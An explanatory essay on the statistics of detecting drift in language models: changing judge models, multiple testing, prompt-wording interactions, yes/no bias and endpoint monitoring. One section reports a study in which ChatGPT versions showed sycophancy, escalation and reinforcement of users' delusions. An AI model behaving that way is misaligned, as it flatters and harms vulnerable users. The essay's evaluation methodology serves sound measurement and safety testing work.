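Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight judges score a fixed collection of machine-learning research proposals, so every consistent difference in the scores came from the judge. Qwen 3.6 was 0.33 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 appeared slightly stricter than Gemma 3, but the difference was within the noise on the main pool of proposals.

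If a new judge scores replies 0.33 standard deviations higher than the old one, the difference is enough to create a false finding of drift. Suppose an evaluator scores 200 independent replies from an unchanged model with the old judge and another 200 with the new one. The standard error of the difference is 0.1 standard deviations, so the evaluator would find a significant improvement about nine times in ten. With 50 replies per judge, this would happen only about four times in ten, so collecting more data makes the wrong conclusion more likely.

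The third judge, Mistral-Small 3.2, failed differently by giving 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each one. If a judge like that were used to track drift, its scores would stay almost flat however much the tested model changed.

These cases need different repairs, and Zhang and Yang separate three of them. If all scores have moved together, the evaluator can convert the old scale to the new one. If the new judge ranks the replies in a different order, the evaluator has to rescore them, because two replies with the same old score may now deserve different ones and no conversion can account for that. If the judge has stopped distinguishing between replies, the evaluator shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on known examples before it scores anything that matters. In their data, a conversion curve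 corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals, so it would be a weak fix on its own.

A newer or larger judge is also not necessarily a better one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges on four datasets and found a robust gain between neighboring models only from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion one. Successive MiniMax releases showed no robust gain. Even when the judge model stays the same, a small edit to its instructions can change a study's conclusions, according to *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*.

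The simplest protection is to store every raw reply with its prompt and settings, and to score the whole series with one frozen judge, preferably an open-weight one because the evaluator can keep a copy. If the judge later changes or a better one appears, the evaluator can rescore the old replies along with the new ones, which would be impossible if only the scores had been kept. In the October study, Kaplan applied a second scorer to replies already on file. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and replies, so a reader who thinks it unfair to fail GPT-4 for writing "Yes" with a capital letter can rescore them under a different rule.

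Kaplan's argument that a fixed judge's biases cancel holds only for biases that affect old and new replies equally. Yang and colleagues found that even stronger judges keep some preference for longer replies. If the new version of a model writes longer replies, that preference will show up as an improvement, and the null test won't detect this because both of its samples come from the same version. Having people score a small set of replies from both versions would help show whether this is happening.

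*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses human scores to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. Since the examples and human scores don't change, a lasting shift in the gap between judge and human scores can only come from the judge. Li replaced one Gemini judge with another partway through a stream of evaluations, and the method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

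People's standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes in which people compare two models' replies and may answer that "both are bad". The share of such votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models that had not changed. The average rise was 1.40 points a month, which would be about 17 points over a year. Subtracting each month's shift, estimated from other pairs of unchanged models, reduced the trend to 0.19 points a month.

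### Checking many traits every month

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. A team that checks 20 traits every month runs 240 tests a year, so it should expect 240 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms even if the model never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given month is 64%.

The team could demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5% threshold by 240. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole year at or below 5%, but an estimate then has to be at least 3.7 standard errors from zero to count, and the minimum detectable drift grows from 2.8 to about 4.5 standard errors. For Kaplan's self-interest questions, that minimum would rise from about 3 points to 5 in the steadiest configuration and from 11 points to nearly 18 in the noisiest. Less severe corrections limit the share of reported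 changes that are false. Zhang and Yang applied such a correction to eleven results, and the Gemma judge's apparent strictness on a set of specially built examples, with a p-value of about 0.045, was no longer statistically significant.

Retesting often takes fewer resources. If the team repeats every test that gives a positive result, using fresh replies from both versions, and reports only the results that recur, false alarms fall from 12 a year to 0.6. But a real drift at the minimum detectable size has an 80% chance of being detected in each test, and so only a 64% chance of being detected in both.

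Each comparison needs new replies from both versions, because chance error in a baseline sample affects every comparison made with it. A team that compares every month with the same sample from January could get the same false alarm each time and mistake the repetition for confirmation. In a pilot for the September study, Kaplan compared several configurations with a single baseline sample, and about half the variance in their scores was shared. Averaging two baseline samples cut the shared part to 12%.

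Retesting with new questions also corrects overestimates of how much a trait changed. The largest changes in a first round of tests are partly the largest because of noise. In Kaplan's preliminary run, self-interest fell by about 18 points after fully harmful training, but on newly written questions it fell by 12.

Testing for a change after every new reply produces many more false alarms. Li reran an ordinary 5% test at each new observation, which the paper describes as common industry practice, and got a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative is a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, at each observation, bets part of it that the score has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

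## How much of an apparent change belongs to the prompt?

Even with a fixed judge and plenty of questions, a measured change can depend on how the evaluator words the prompt. A small experiment in the 2023 study of ChatGPT shows this. Chen and colleagues asked their prime-number questions once with an instruction to think step by step and once with a request for only a yes or no.

| Model | Prompt | March | June | Change |
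|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
| GPT-4 | Answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% | +26.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Answer only | 50.5% | 60.4% | +9.9 points |

GPT-4's accuracy fell 24.3 points further under the step-by-step prompt than under the other one. This difference is the version-by-prompt interaction, the part of a change between versions that differs from one prompt wording to another. For GPT-3.5, which improved, the interaction is 16.7 points. Each has a standard error of about 3 points if the four accuracies are independent, so chance is a poor explanation. (The paper's text says that the instruction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 6.3 points in March, but the accuracies in its table show a drop of 0.9.)

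The replies suggest why the interaction arose. GPT-4 had stopped showing its working by June, so the two prompts gave almost the same accuracy. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help the scored answer, but in June it reasoned first.

On the happy-number task, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed a clear change in accuracy between March and June only when the prompt included the step-by-step instruction. Chen and colleagues report that the instruction added 56.6 points to GPT-4's accuracy in March and 3.2 in June. Subtracting these gains gives 27.0% and 32.0% without the instruction, a rise of 5 points, compared with a fall of 48 points with it. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose 17.6 points over the same period with the instruction and fell 4.6 without it. The two changes without the instruction are within the noise for 500 questions, and the scores behind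 them are no better than always giving the same answer would earn.

### Separating the version from the wording

A simple model separates the parts of a score. Let Y be the score of one reply from version v to prompt p:

Y = M + V(v) + P(p) + VP(v, p) + ε

M is the overall average, V(v) is the effect of the version on all prompts alike, and P(p) is the effect of the prompt on all versions alike. VP(v, p) is the interaction and ε is sampling error. If an evaluator gives the same prompt to versions 1 and 2, the difference is

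Δ(p) = [V(2) − V(1)] + [VP(2, p) − VP(1, p)] + [ε₂ − ε₁]

The prompt effect P(p) cancels because it is the same for both versions. A clumsy prompt that lowers every version's score by ten points therefore doesn't affect the measured drift. The interaction doesn't cancel, because it is the part of the prompt's effect that differs between versions.

Between versions, GPT-4's score on the prime-number task fell 32.9 points under the step-by-step prompt and 8.6 points under the other prompt, an average drop of 20.75 points. By this measure, about 21 of the 33 points lost under the step-by-step prompt come from the version change, and about 12 from how that change combined with the prompt. The split depends on which prompts are averaged, so including a third prompt would have changed it.

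A null test gives no warning of this problem, because the interaction cancels when both samples come from the same version.

Using more prompts does help. Suppose the evaluator gives both versions the same K prompts and collects R replies to each. The average difference between the versions then has variance

2σ²(VP)/K + 2σ²(ε)/(KR)

where σ²(VP) is the variance of the interaction terms and σ²(ε) is the variance of single replies around their expected score. (Neither is the drift variance, σ².) The factor of 2 appears because each version contributes its own error.

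The formula assumes that the evaluator draws the prompts at random from all the wordings of interest, and that the interaction terms and the replies are independent of one another. Successive versions probably react to wording in some of the same ways. If their interaction terms have a correlation of ρ, the first part of the formula is multiplied by 1 − ρ. If the evaluator uses different prompts for the two versions, the prompt effect no longer cancels and adds 2σ²(P)/K. The formula also leaves out the error from the choice of questions.

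In this invented example, the interaction has a standard deviation of 10 points, and a single reply has a standard deviation of 50 points, the maximum for a score that is either 0 or 1. The evaluator can collect at most 100 replies per version.

| Prompts (K) | Replies to each (R) | Variance from interaction | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 15.8 points |
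| 5 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 9.5 points |
| 25 | 4 | 8 | 50 | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 7.2 points |

Spreading 100 replies over 25 prompts instead of one halves the standard error and lowers the minimum detectable drift from 44 points to 21. With a single prompt, even an unlimited number of replies would leave a standard error of 14.1 points.

An evaluator who left out the interaction would calculate a standard error of 7.1 points for the one-prompt test. Even if the average over all wordings had not changed, a test at the 5% level would then find a significant change 38% of the time. With 1,000 replies per version, it would do so 76% of the time, because the extra replies reduce the calculated error but barely reduce the real one. Over a longer series, the interaction would also inflate the apparent drift variance.

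*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to judges, questions and temperature. The same problem appeared in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew.

### How large are the effects of wording?

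Everything in the example depends on the invented 10 points, and published measurements of wording effects range from negligible to enormous.

One of the higher estimates comes from *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge. The researchers' software, BenchDrift, reworded each problem in about 20 ways, and a second language model discarded any version whose correct answer had changed. "Drift" here means change across wordings, not over time. On average, the share of problems that a model solved under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved under every wording. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the grade-school mathematics problems in their original wording, 38.2% under every wording and 99.2%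 under at least one.

These gaps are much larger than the change in score that a typical rewording causes. A model that is right 95% of the time under any wording, with independent errors, would answer all 21 wordings correctly on only 34% of problems, even though no wording is harder than another. Thakur and colleagues collected only one reply per wording and ran no null test, although replies can vary even at the zero temperature they used. No human checked that the rewordings kept their meaning.

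The comparison of types of rewording is more useful for measuring drift. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong, while adding blank space did so for 11.7%. The most damaging rewordings were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. If the rankings are about as similar for successive versions of one model, much of the wording effect is common to both versions and will cancel when they are compared.

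In a study of moral judgment, too, the effect of rewording depended heavily on the kind of rewording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum and asked who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8% in a smaller sample, and removing the instructions and the fixed list of verdicts altered 55%.

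Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits changed verdicts no more often than chance would, because the models' verdicts varied across three repeated runs on 4% to 13% of disputes. That baseline is too high. It counts a dispute if any of the three runs differs, whereas an edit counts as altering a verdict only if one new answer differs from the majority of the three. If a model gives one of two verdicts 90% of the time, three runs disagree 27% of the time, but a new answer differs from their majority only 12% of the time. So the small edits probably did alter some verdicts, though only a few percent of them.

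The same format change affected the models unequally. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions into the system prompt, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, come closest to measuring the interaction between releases. They altered the prompts of widely used benchmarks and found that a single alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases, which couldn't happen if every model's score fell by the same amount. They tested two Meta releases, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, among other models. The table gives the largest drop in score within each type of alteration, averaged over six benchmarks.

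| Alteration | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Effect on the measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra characters around the prompt | 10.5 points | 6.7 points | +3.9 points |
| Added personas or emotional phrases | 5.3 points | 1.9 points | +3.4 points |
| Typos and spacing errors | 7.1 points | 7.5 points | −0.4 points |
| Paraphrases | 0.0 points | 0.9 points | −0.9 points |

The measured improvement from one release to the next would differ by almost 5 points depending on whether the prompts had extra characters or were paraphrased. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that wording accounts for up to half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. The true share may be lower, because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from sampling noise.

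Other estimates are far lower. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that the prompt's contribution, including its interaction with the model, was small compared with other sources of variance.

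The disagreement is partly about which prompts count as versions of the same question. Messing requires them to share the task, the answer format and the level of reasoning, which would rule out comparing Chen and colleagues' two prompts. Careful paraphrases usually have small effects, and changes to the format or the reasoning often have large ones. But this isn't a reliable rule, since one of the three prompting strategies in *Knowledge without Wisdom* was step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, also lost 5.7 points on its worst paraphrases in Romanou and colleagues' tests. An evaluator therefore can't safely use another study's value for the interaction and needs to run a small pilot on the actual task.

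### What a flipped question can miss

Evaluators often ask a question about values along with its opposite. A model that answers "Do you approve?" with yes should answer "Do you oppose?" with no. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang shows that this check can miss part of the bias. The study ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, using ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

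Each dilemma has one course of action that breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit and one that keeps the rule. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses breaking the rule when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

A model that always answers "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. A prompt that asked only whether it approves would make it seem firmly opposed.

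A change in this bias between versions is a version-by-prompt interaction, and it can be large. With reasoning off and "yes" printed first, the bias was −0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +0.07 for Claude Sonnet 5. If the models' stance had stayed the same, this shift would have made willingness to break the rule appear to rise by 49 points on the question about approval and fall by 49 points on the question about opposition. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because about a fifth of Sonnet 4.5's replies could not be read as a plain yes or no.

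Huang also reversed the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared, to separate the pull of a word from the pull of its position. If d₁ is the bias with "yes" first and d₂ the bias with "no" first, then

word effect = ½(d₁ + d₂)

position effect = ½(d₁ − d₂)

For Sonnet 4.5, the −0.91 splits into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position, so the model was more likely to choose "no" and also more likely to choose whichever option came last.

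The word effect still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes. Flipping the question and reversing the order can't separate the two, because "yes" always gives the affirmative verdict in a yes-or-no question. Huang separated them by replacing the words with neutral labels. One form told the model to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, another reversed the labels, and both appeared with "approve" and "oppose" and in both orders. A model that treats the two questions as opposites gives the affirmative verdict in exactly half of these forms. Huang calls the excess over half, on a scale from −1 to +1, verdict attachment.

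With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna passes the flipped-question check, with a bias of −0.08 that is indistinguishable from zero. But its verdict attachment is +0.42, the highest in the study, meaning it gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time. The yes-or-no forms can't show whether a pull towards the word "no" hides this tendency in ordinary questions or the tendency appears only when the answers are coded.

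The check could also miss a change if an evaluator tracked only the bias on the flipped question. When Huang raised Luna's reasoning effort from none to low to high, its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22, but that bias barely moved.

However, verdict attachment depends on wording. When Huang replaced the single-word switch between "approve" and "oppose" with two fully rewritten questions, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not clearly different from zero. The word effect went from close to zero to −0.29. So the +0.42 describes how Luna responds to one way of flipping a question, not a fixed trait of the model.

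An interaction can also arise when a model's sensitivity to wording stays constant. Huang fits the endorsement probabilities with a logistic curve:

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance, measured separately with numerical ratings, m is the effect of the wording, and s is how gradually the answer changes as the stance does. With invented values of m = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the two wordings give 66% and 34% when θ is 0, and 97% and 88% when θ is 0.8. If a new version's stance moved from 0 to 0.8 while m and s stayed the same, it would appear to change by about 30 points under the first wording and 54 under the second.

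Wording therefore matters most when the model is nearly undecided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found the same pattern. Edits most often changed a model's verdict on the disputes where its verdict also varied between identical runs. Kaplan advises choosing questions on which the model starts away from both ends of the scale, but these questions are also the most sensitive to wording, so they need more prompts.

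### Choosing the prompts

With a fixed number of runs, an evaluator can estimate the average change more precisely by testing more wordings than by repeating the same ones. When Huang varied the scale and phrasing of the numerical ratings, noise between repeated replies accounted for only 9.8% of the variation between forms in the median configuration. Repeats also do little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code generation, found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same problem, which leaves 5% to 41% of the variance for repeats to reduce.

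A pilot can show which factors besides the prompt to vary. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording accounted for under 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge for 43.8%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the one-prompt, one-judge design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

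Paraphrases written by a language model may understate how sensitive a model is to its prompt. Romanou and colleagues found that they affected results less than typos or stray characters did, and suggest that the paraphrasing model may standardize the language and so make questions easier. If customers write in a hurry, tidy paraphrases don't represent their prompts well. Testing too few wordings can also miss questions whose results depend on the wording. In Thakur and colleagues' data, testing one rewording revealed 30% of the problems whose result changed under the full set, while testing five revealed 74% and testing ten revealed 93%.

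Crossed formats such as Huang's are worth the extra calls when the answer is a forced choice, because their design cancels known biases. But they cancel only the biases the evaluator thought to cross, as Luna's response to the rewritten questions shows.

Free-text answers remove the labels. Huang asked models to state in their own words what they would do, and two judge models then classified the replies. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of replies, and they never assigned opposite choices to any of these. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings.

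That success may depend on offering only two possible actions and explicitly asking for a choice. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the disputes with no instructions, 21% of the replies contained no verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Two people who sorted a sample of these replies into five verdicts agreed on 66.1% of them. Free-text replies also need a judge to classify them, and that judge has to stay the same throughout the series.

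These remedies all estimate an average over wordings, which a customer may not care about. A company that has built software around one prompt is affected by both the version effect and the interaction for that prompt. In the invented example, 100 replies per version to the company's own prompt would measure its change with a standard error of 7.1 points. Predicting that change from the average of 25 other prompts would give an error of about 16 points, so the company should test the prompt it uses, with many repeats.

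A developer who wants to claim that a model still refuses dangerous requests after an update needs to test many wordings of those requests, since users will phrase them differently. The developer also needs to know how much the change varies between wordings, because a model could become safer on average while becoming less safe under a wording that an attacker can find.

Measuring that variation takes far more data. With 25 prompts and four replies to each, the changes under individual prompts would have a variance of 1,450 in the invented example, with only 200 of it due to the interaction. The chance error in a variance estimated from 25 prompts is about 420, so the test couldn't reliably detect the interaction. With 100 replies to each prompt, the total variance falls to 250 and its chance error to about 70. The test can then detect the interaction, but it needs 2,500 replies per version.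 A team that can't collect that many can still publish the change under each prompt separately, so that later rounds with the same prompts can show which differences persist.

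## What have repeated tests of chatbots under one model name shown since?

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots' behavior on two dates. Later projects have tested one model name daily for months or retested it after some weeks. Their results range from no measurable change in four weeks to a complete reversal in two months, and the largest reported changes come from the comparisons with the weakest controls.

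### Two steps in 207 days

In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day, starting on March 5, 2023, the same month as the 2023 study. The name was an alias for the latest version of the model behind ChatGPT. They scored the replies by ROUGE-1 precision, the share of a reply's words that also appear in a human answer to the same question. This is a poor measure of quality, but it is sensitive to changes in style.

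| Period in 2023 | Days | Average score | Standard deviation of daily scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 – March 23 | 18 | 0.2816 | 0.0035 |
| March 24 – May 9 | 46 | 0.2965 | 0.0020 |
| May 10 – June 27 | 46 | 0.2960 | 0.0019 |
| June 28 – August 14 | 48 | 0.2457 | 0.0015 |
| August 15 – October 2 | 49 | 0.2457 | 0.0016 |

The score rose by 17 standard errors on March 24 and fell by 142 on June 28. Within each of the two long stretches that followed, the first and second halves differ by no more than chance would produce. Tu and colleagues attribute both changes to new versions, and note that OpenAI pointed the alias to a new version about two weeks after releasing it. A straight line fitted to all 207 days would slope downwards, even though the score never declined gradually.

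They also ran 20 language tasks, with 38,730 questions, once a month from March to September. They marked a change only if it exceeded 10% of the previous month's score, and 10 of the 120 monthly changes did. Nine of those were on tasks whose answer is an emoji or an emotion, where scores were so low (16% to 30%) that a change of two or three points was enough to be marked. The tenth was a fall in reading comprehension on the SQuAD dataset, from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April.

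The 10% rule hides a good deal, however. Between June and July, scores fell on 16 of the 20 tasks, and spam detection dropped from 82.4% to 74.8% without earning a mark. Averaging the size of the change over all 20 tasks, whatever its direction, gives a clearer picture:

| Months compared | Average change | Step in the daily record |
|---|---|---|
| March to April | 1.9 points | March 24 |
| April to May | 0.6 points | None |
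| May to June | 0.8 points | None |
| June to July | 3.0 points | June 28 |
| July to August | 1.6 points | None |
| August to September | 1.1 points | None |

The two largest averages coincide with the two steps. But the July-to-August figure is nearly as large as the March-to-April one, so the monthly scores alone could not have shown that the model changed in March. The change was detectable in the daily record because it had dozens of measurements on either side of the step.

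### A reversal in ChatGPT-5

Records of newer models show larger changes but give fewer dates. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users sliding into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders checked each reply for four positive behaviors (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to help) and four negative ones (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice), and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

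The team tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with a run from mid-August. In August, negative behaviors outweighed positive ones by roughly ten to one. In October, according to the paper, positive behaviors outweighed negative ones by a ratio of the same order of magnitude.

The August data came from a separate run of SpiralBench, an existing benchmark by Samuel Paech, who also co-authored the later paper. SpiralBench used 30 opening messages and nine grading criteria, but Kirgis and colleagues kept only the 14 messages that both runs shared. The figures for both dates come from the same judge, a dated snapshot of GPT-5. GPT-4o's scores through the API, which served as a control, were about the same in both runs, so a general change in the judge, the simulated user or the procedure is unlikely to have produced the reversal.

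The control is imperfect. In October, human graders scored GPT-4o's negative behaviors at 12.70 per turn and its positive ones at 0.29. With scores that lopsided, a change in procedure that shifted the balance somewhat could easily go unnoticed. A change in settings could also affect one model and not the other. Because the simulated user reacts to each reply, a small early difference can grow over 20 turns.

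The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The tenfold figure for October comes from the GPT-5 judge, while human graders gave the same conversations 5.05 for positive behaviors and 1.95 for negative ones, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. The difference of 3.1 is two to three standard errors above zero, depending on how correlated the two scores are. Such ratios are unstable when one score is small, because a judge that overlooks a few mild instances of flattery can double them. Human graders did not score the August conversations, so their ratio for that month is unknown.

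OpenAI most likely put a different snapshot behind the alias. Its documentation says that the name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so customers should expect the model behind it to change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in mid-October that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. His statement is consistent with the direction of the reversal but doesn't show when it happened.

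Even a correct measurement of the alias may not describe what ChatGPT's users saw. In the same October tests, research assistants also pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT itself:

| Model and route | Negative behaviors per turn | Positive behaviors per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

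When tested through the chat window instead of the API, GPT-4o showed 42% fewer negative behaviors and eight times as many positive ones. An evaluator who switched from one to the other between two test dates would have recorded a large change even if GPT-4o's behavior in each had stayed the same.

### An effect that fell to exactly zero

A dated snapshot of a model is not supposed to change, but Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims to have observed one changing. The study is about agents that adjust their behavior according to a judge model's verdicts. An agent has 11 strategies, each a short instruction such as "Derive from first principles", and a weight for each that sets how often it uses the strategy. In every round, the agent picks a strategy at random according to the weights and answers a task. The judge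 compares the answer with one written under a standard strategy. The chosen strategy's weight goes up if the agent's answer wins and down if it loses.

Liu wanted to know whether habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another. The measure compares the weights after training on task type B alone, w(B), with the weights after training on A and then B, w(A→B):

γ = ‖w(A→B) − w(B)‖ / ‖w(B)‖

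A value of zero means the two sets of weights are identical. Eight runs in May 2026, with the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as judge, averaged 1.176 for text tasks followed by visual ones, with values from 0.74 to 1.74. All eight runs in June gave exactly zero. Liu confirmed that the protocol and model name had not changed and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

A fault in the test software is more plausible. An update could remove a judge's preferences, but that would not produce exact zeros. The agent picks its strategies at random, so even a judge that chose at random would push the weights in different directions in different runs. In Liu's own simulation of a random judge, the weights end up clearly unequal. The weights can match exactly if they never move from their starting values, for instance because the judge's verdicts don't arrive or the software can't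 read them.

Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. In a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, the weights stayed exactly equal and the measured accuracy was 0%. Liu excluded that result as a data artifact. Exact zeros also appeared in 25 of 30 runs with a judge from Alibaba and in 29 of 30 runs in which DeepSeek's model judged its own answers, and an update at OpenAI can't explain those. Liu suggests that the DeepSeek judge may have been unable to tell the answers apart, but such a judge would also give erratic verdicts, which should change the weights.

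Then, on June 27, Liu tested the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and the effect came back at 1.254 with no zeros in five runs. If OpenAI had permanently changed the snapshot, the effect should have stayed at zero. The May and June runs had gone through a reseller called api2d, which might have had a fault or supplied another model under the GPT-4o name. (The paper calls the DMXAPI run an official API replication in one place and says in another that no such replication was attempted.)

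Liu reports a very large effect size and a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between May and June. These rule out chance, but a broken connection would produce equally strong statistics. The judge's raw replies from June would probably show which explanation is right. If they are missing or unreadable, the software failed to get verdicts, but if they are normal verdicts, the weights should have moved and the fault is in a later step. Both explanations could be partly right if OpenAI or the reseller changed the format of the replies so that Liu's software could no longer read them, much as formatting marks around GPT-4's code caused it to fail LeetCode's judge in 2023. Even then, the zeros would not show that the judge had lost its preferences.

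### The same questions two to four weeks apart

The best evidence of stability comes from prompts that Huang repeated while checking the yes-or-no study of moral dilemmas. Two versions of the test shared some identical prompts, and Huang collected answers to them on separate occasions. All three models ran without reasoning.

| Model | Time between runs | Pairs of answers | Same answer | Change in average stance (95% interval) |
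|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% | −0.007 (−0.019 to +0.005) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% | −0.002 (−0.008 to +0.003) |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% | +0.001 (−0.024 to +0.026) |

Luna changed far more of its answers than the Claude models did, but the changes canceled out. The models ran at a temperature of 1, which allows a lot of random variation. A model that gives its usual answer 92% of the time would agree with itself on about 85% of repeats, so chance alone could explain Luna's figure. Drift should also produce less agreement over longer gaps, but agreement was higher for answers collected about 14 days apart (85.7%) than for those about three days apart (82.5%). The three-day figure rests on only 126 pairs, though.

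Stance runs from −1 to +1, so a change of 0.02 corresponds to a change of one percentage point in how often the model endorses an option. The widest interval in the table allows for a drift of about 1.3 percentage points in either direction. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* presents these figures as a reference for judging other differences, not as proof that the models are unchanged.

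The agreement rates cover only pairs in which both replies gave a readable answer (81% of pairs for Haiku, 74% for Sonnet and 81% for Luna), so they would not reflect a change in how often a model refuses or rambles. The results also do not extend to other settings. Between June and August, one pinned model in the same study stopped reasoning before answering when run at low effort.

### Finding the date of a change

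Both the ChatGPT-5 reversal and the GPT-4o zeros would be easier to interpret if somebody had been monitoring the endpoint (the address to which customers send their requests for a model) and knew which day it changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this, called Stability Monitor. It sends a fixed set of prompts repeatedly, 800 requests in all, and converts the short replies into embeddings, which serve as a fingerprint of the endpoint at that moment.

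To compare an old fingerprint with a new one, the software calculates an energy distance for each prompt:

E = 2 × (average distance between an old reply and a new one) − (average distance between two old replies) − (average distance between two new replies)

Suppose two replies from the same date are 0.50 apart on average, and an old and a new reply are 0.53 apart. Then E = 2 × 0.53 − 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.06. If the model hasn't changed, old and new replies should be no further apart than replies from the same date, so E should be close to zero.

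The software adds up the distances for all prompts and checks the total with a permutation test. It repeatedly mixes the old and new replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the total across all prompts. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a total at least as large as the real one. The monitor compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline and adds up the evidence in a way that allows for repeated checking. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the monitor reports a change and uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

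Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on a model that they hosted themselves, with a fingerprint every hour:

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Different model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| New version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Different serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Lower numerical precision | Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits | 1 |
| Lower temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

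Each change set off one alarm, and the monitor reported stability before and after. This is encouraging, but the monitor had taken only a few fingerprints before each change, too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. The shared baseline could cause false alarms, since any chance error in it carries over to every later comparison.

In normal use, the monitor takes a fingerprint every few hours. At one fingerprint every four hours, a change as subtle as the temperature change would take three days and 14,400 requests to detect, so the alarm can come several days after the change.

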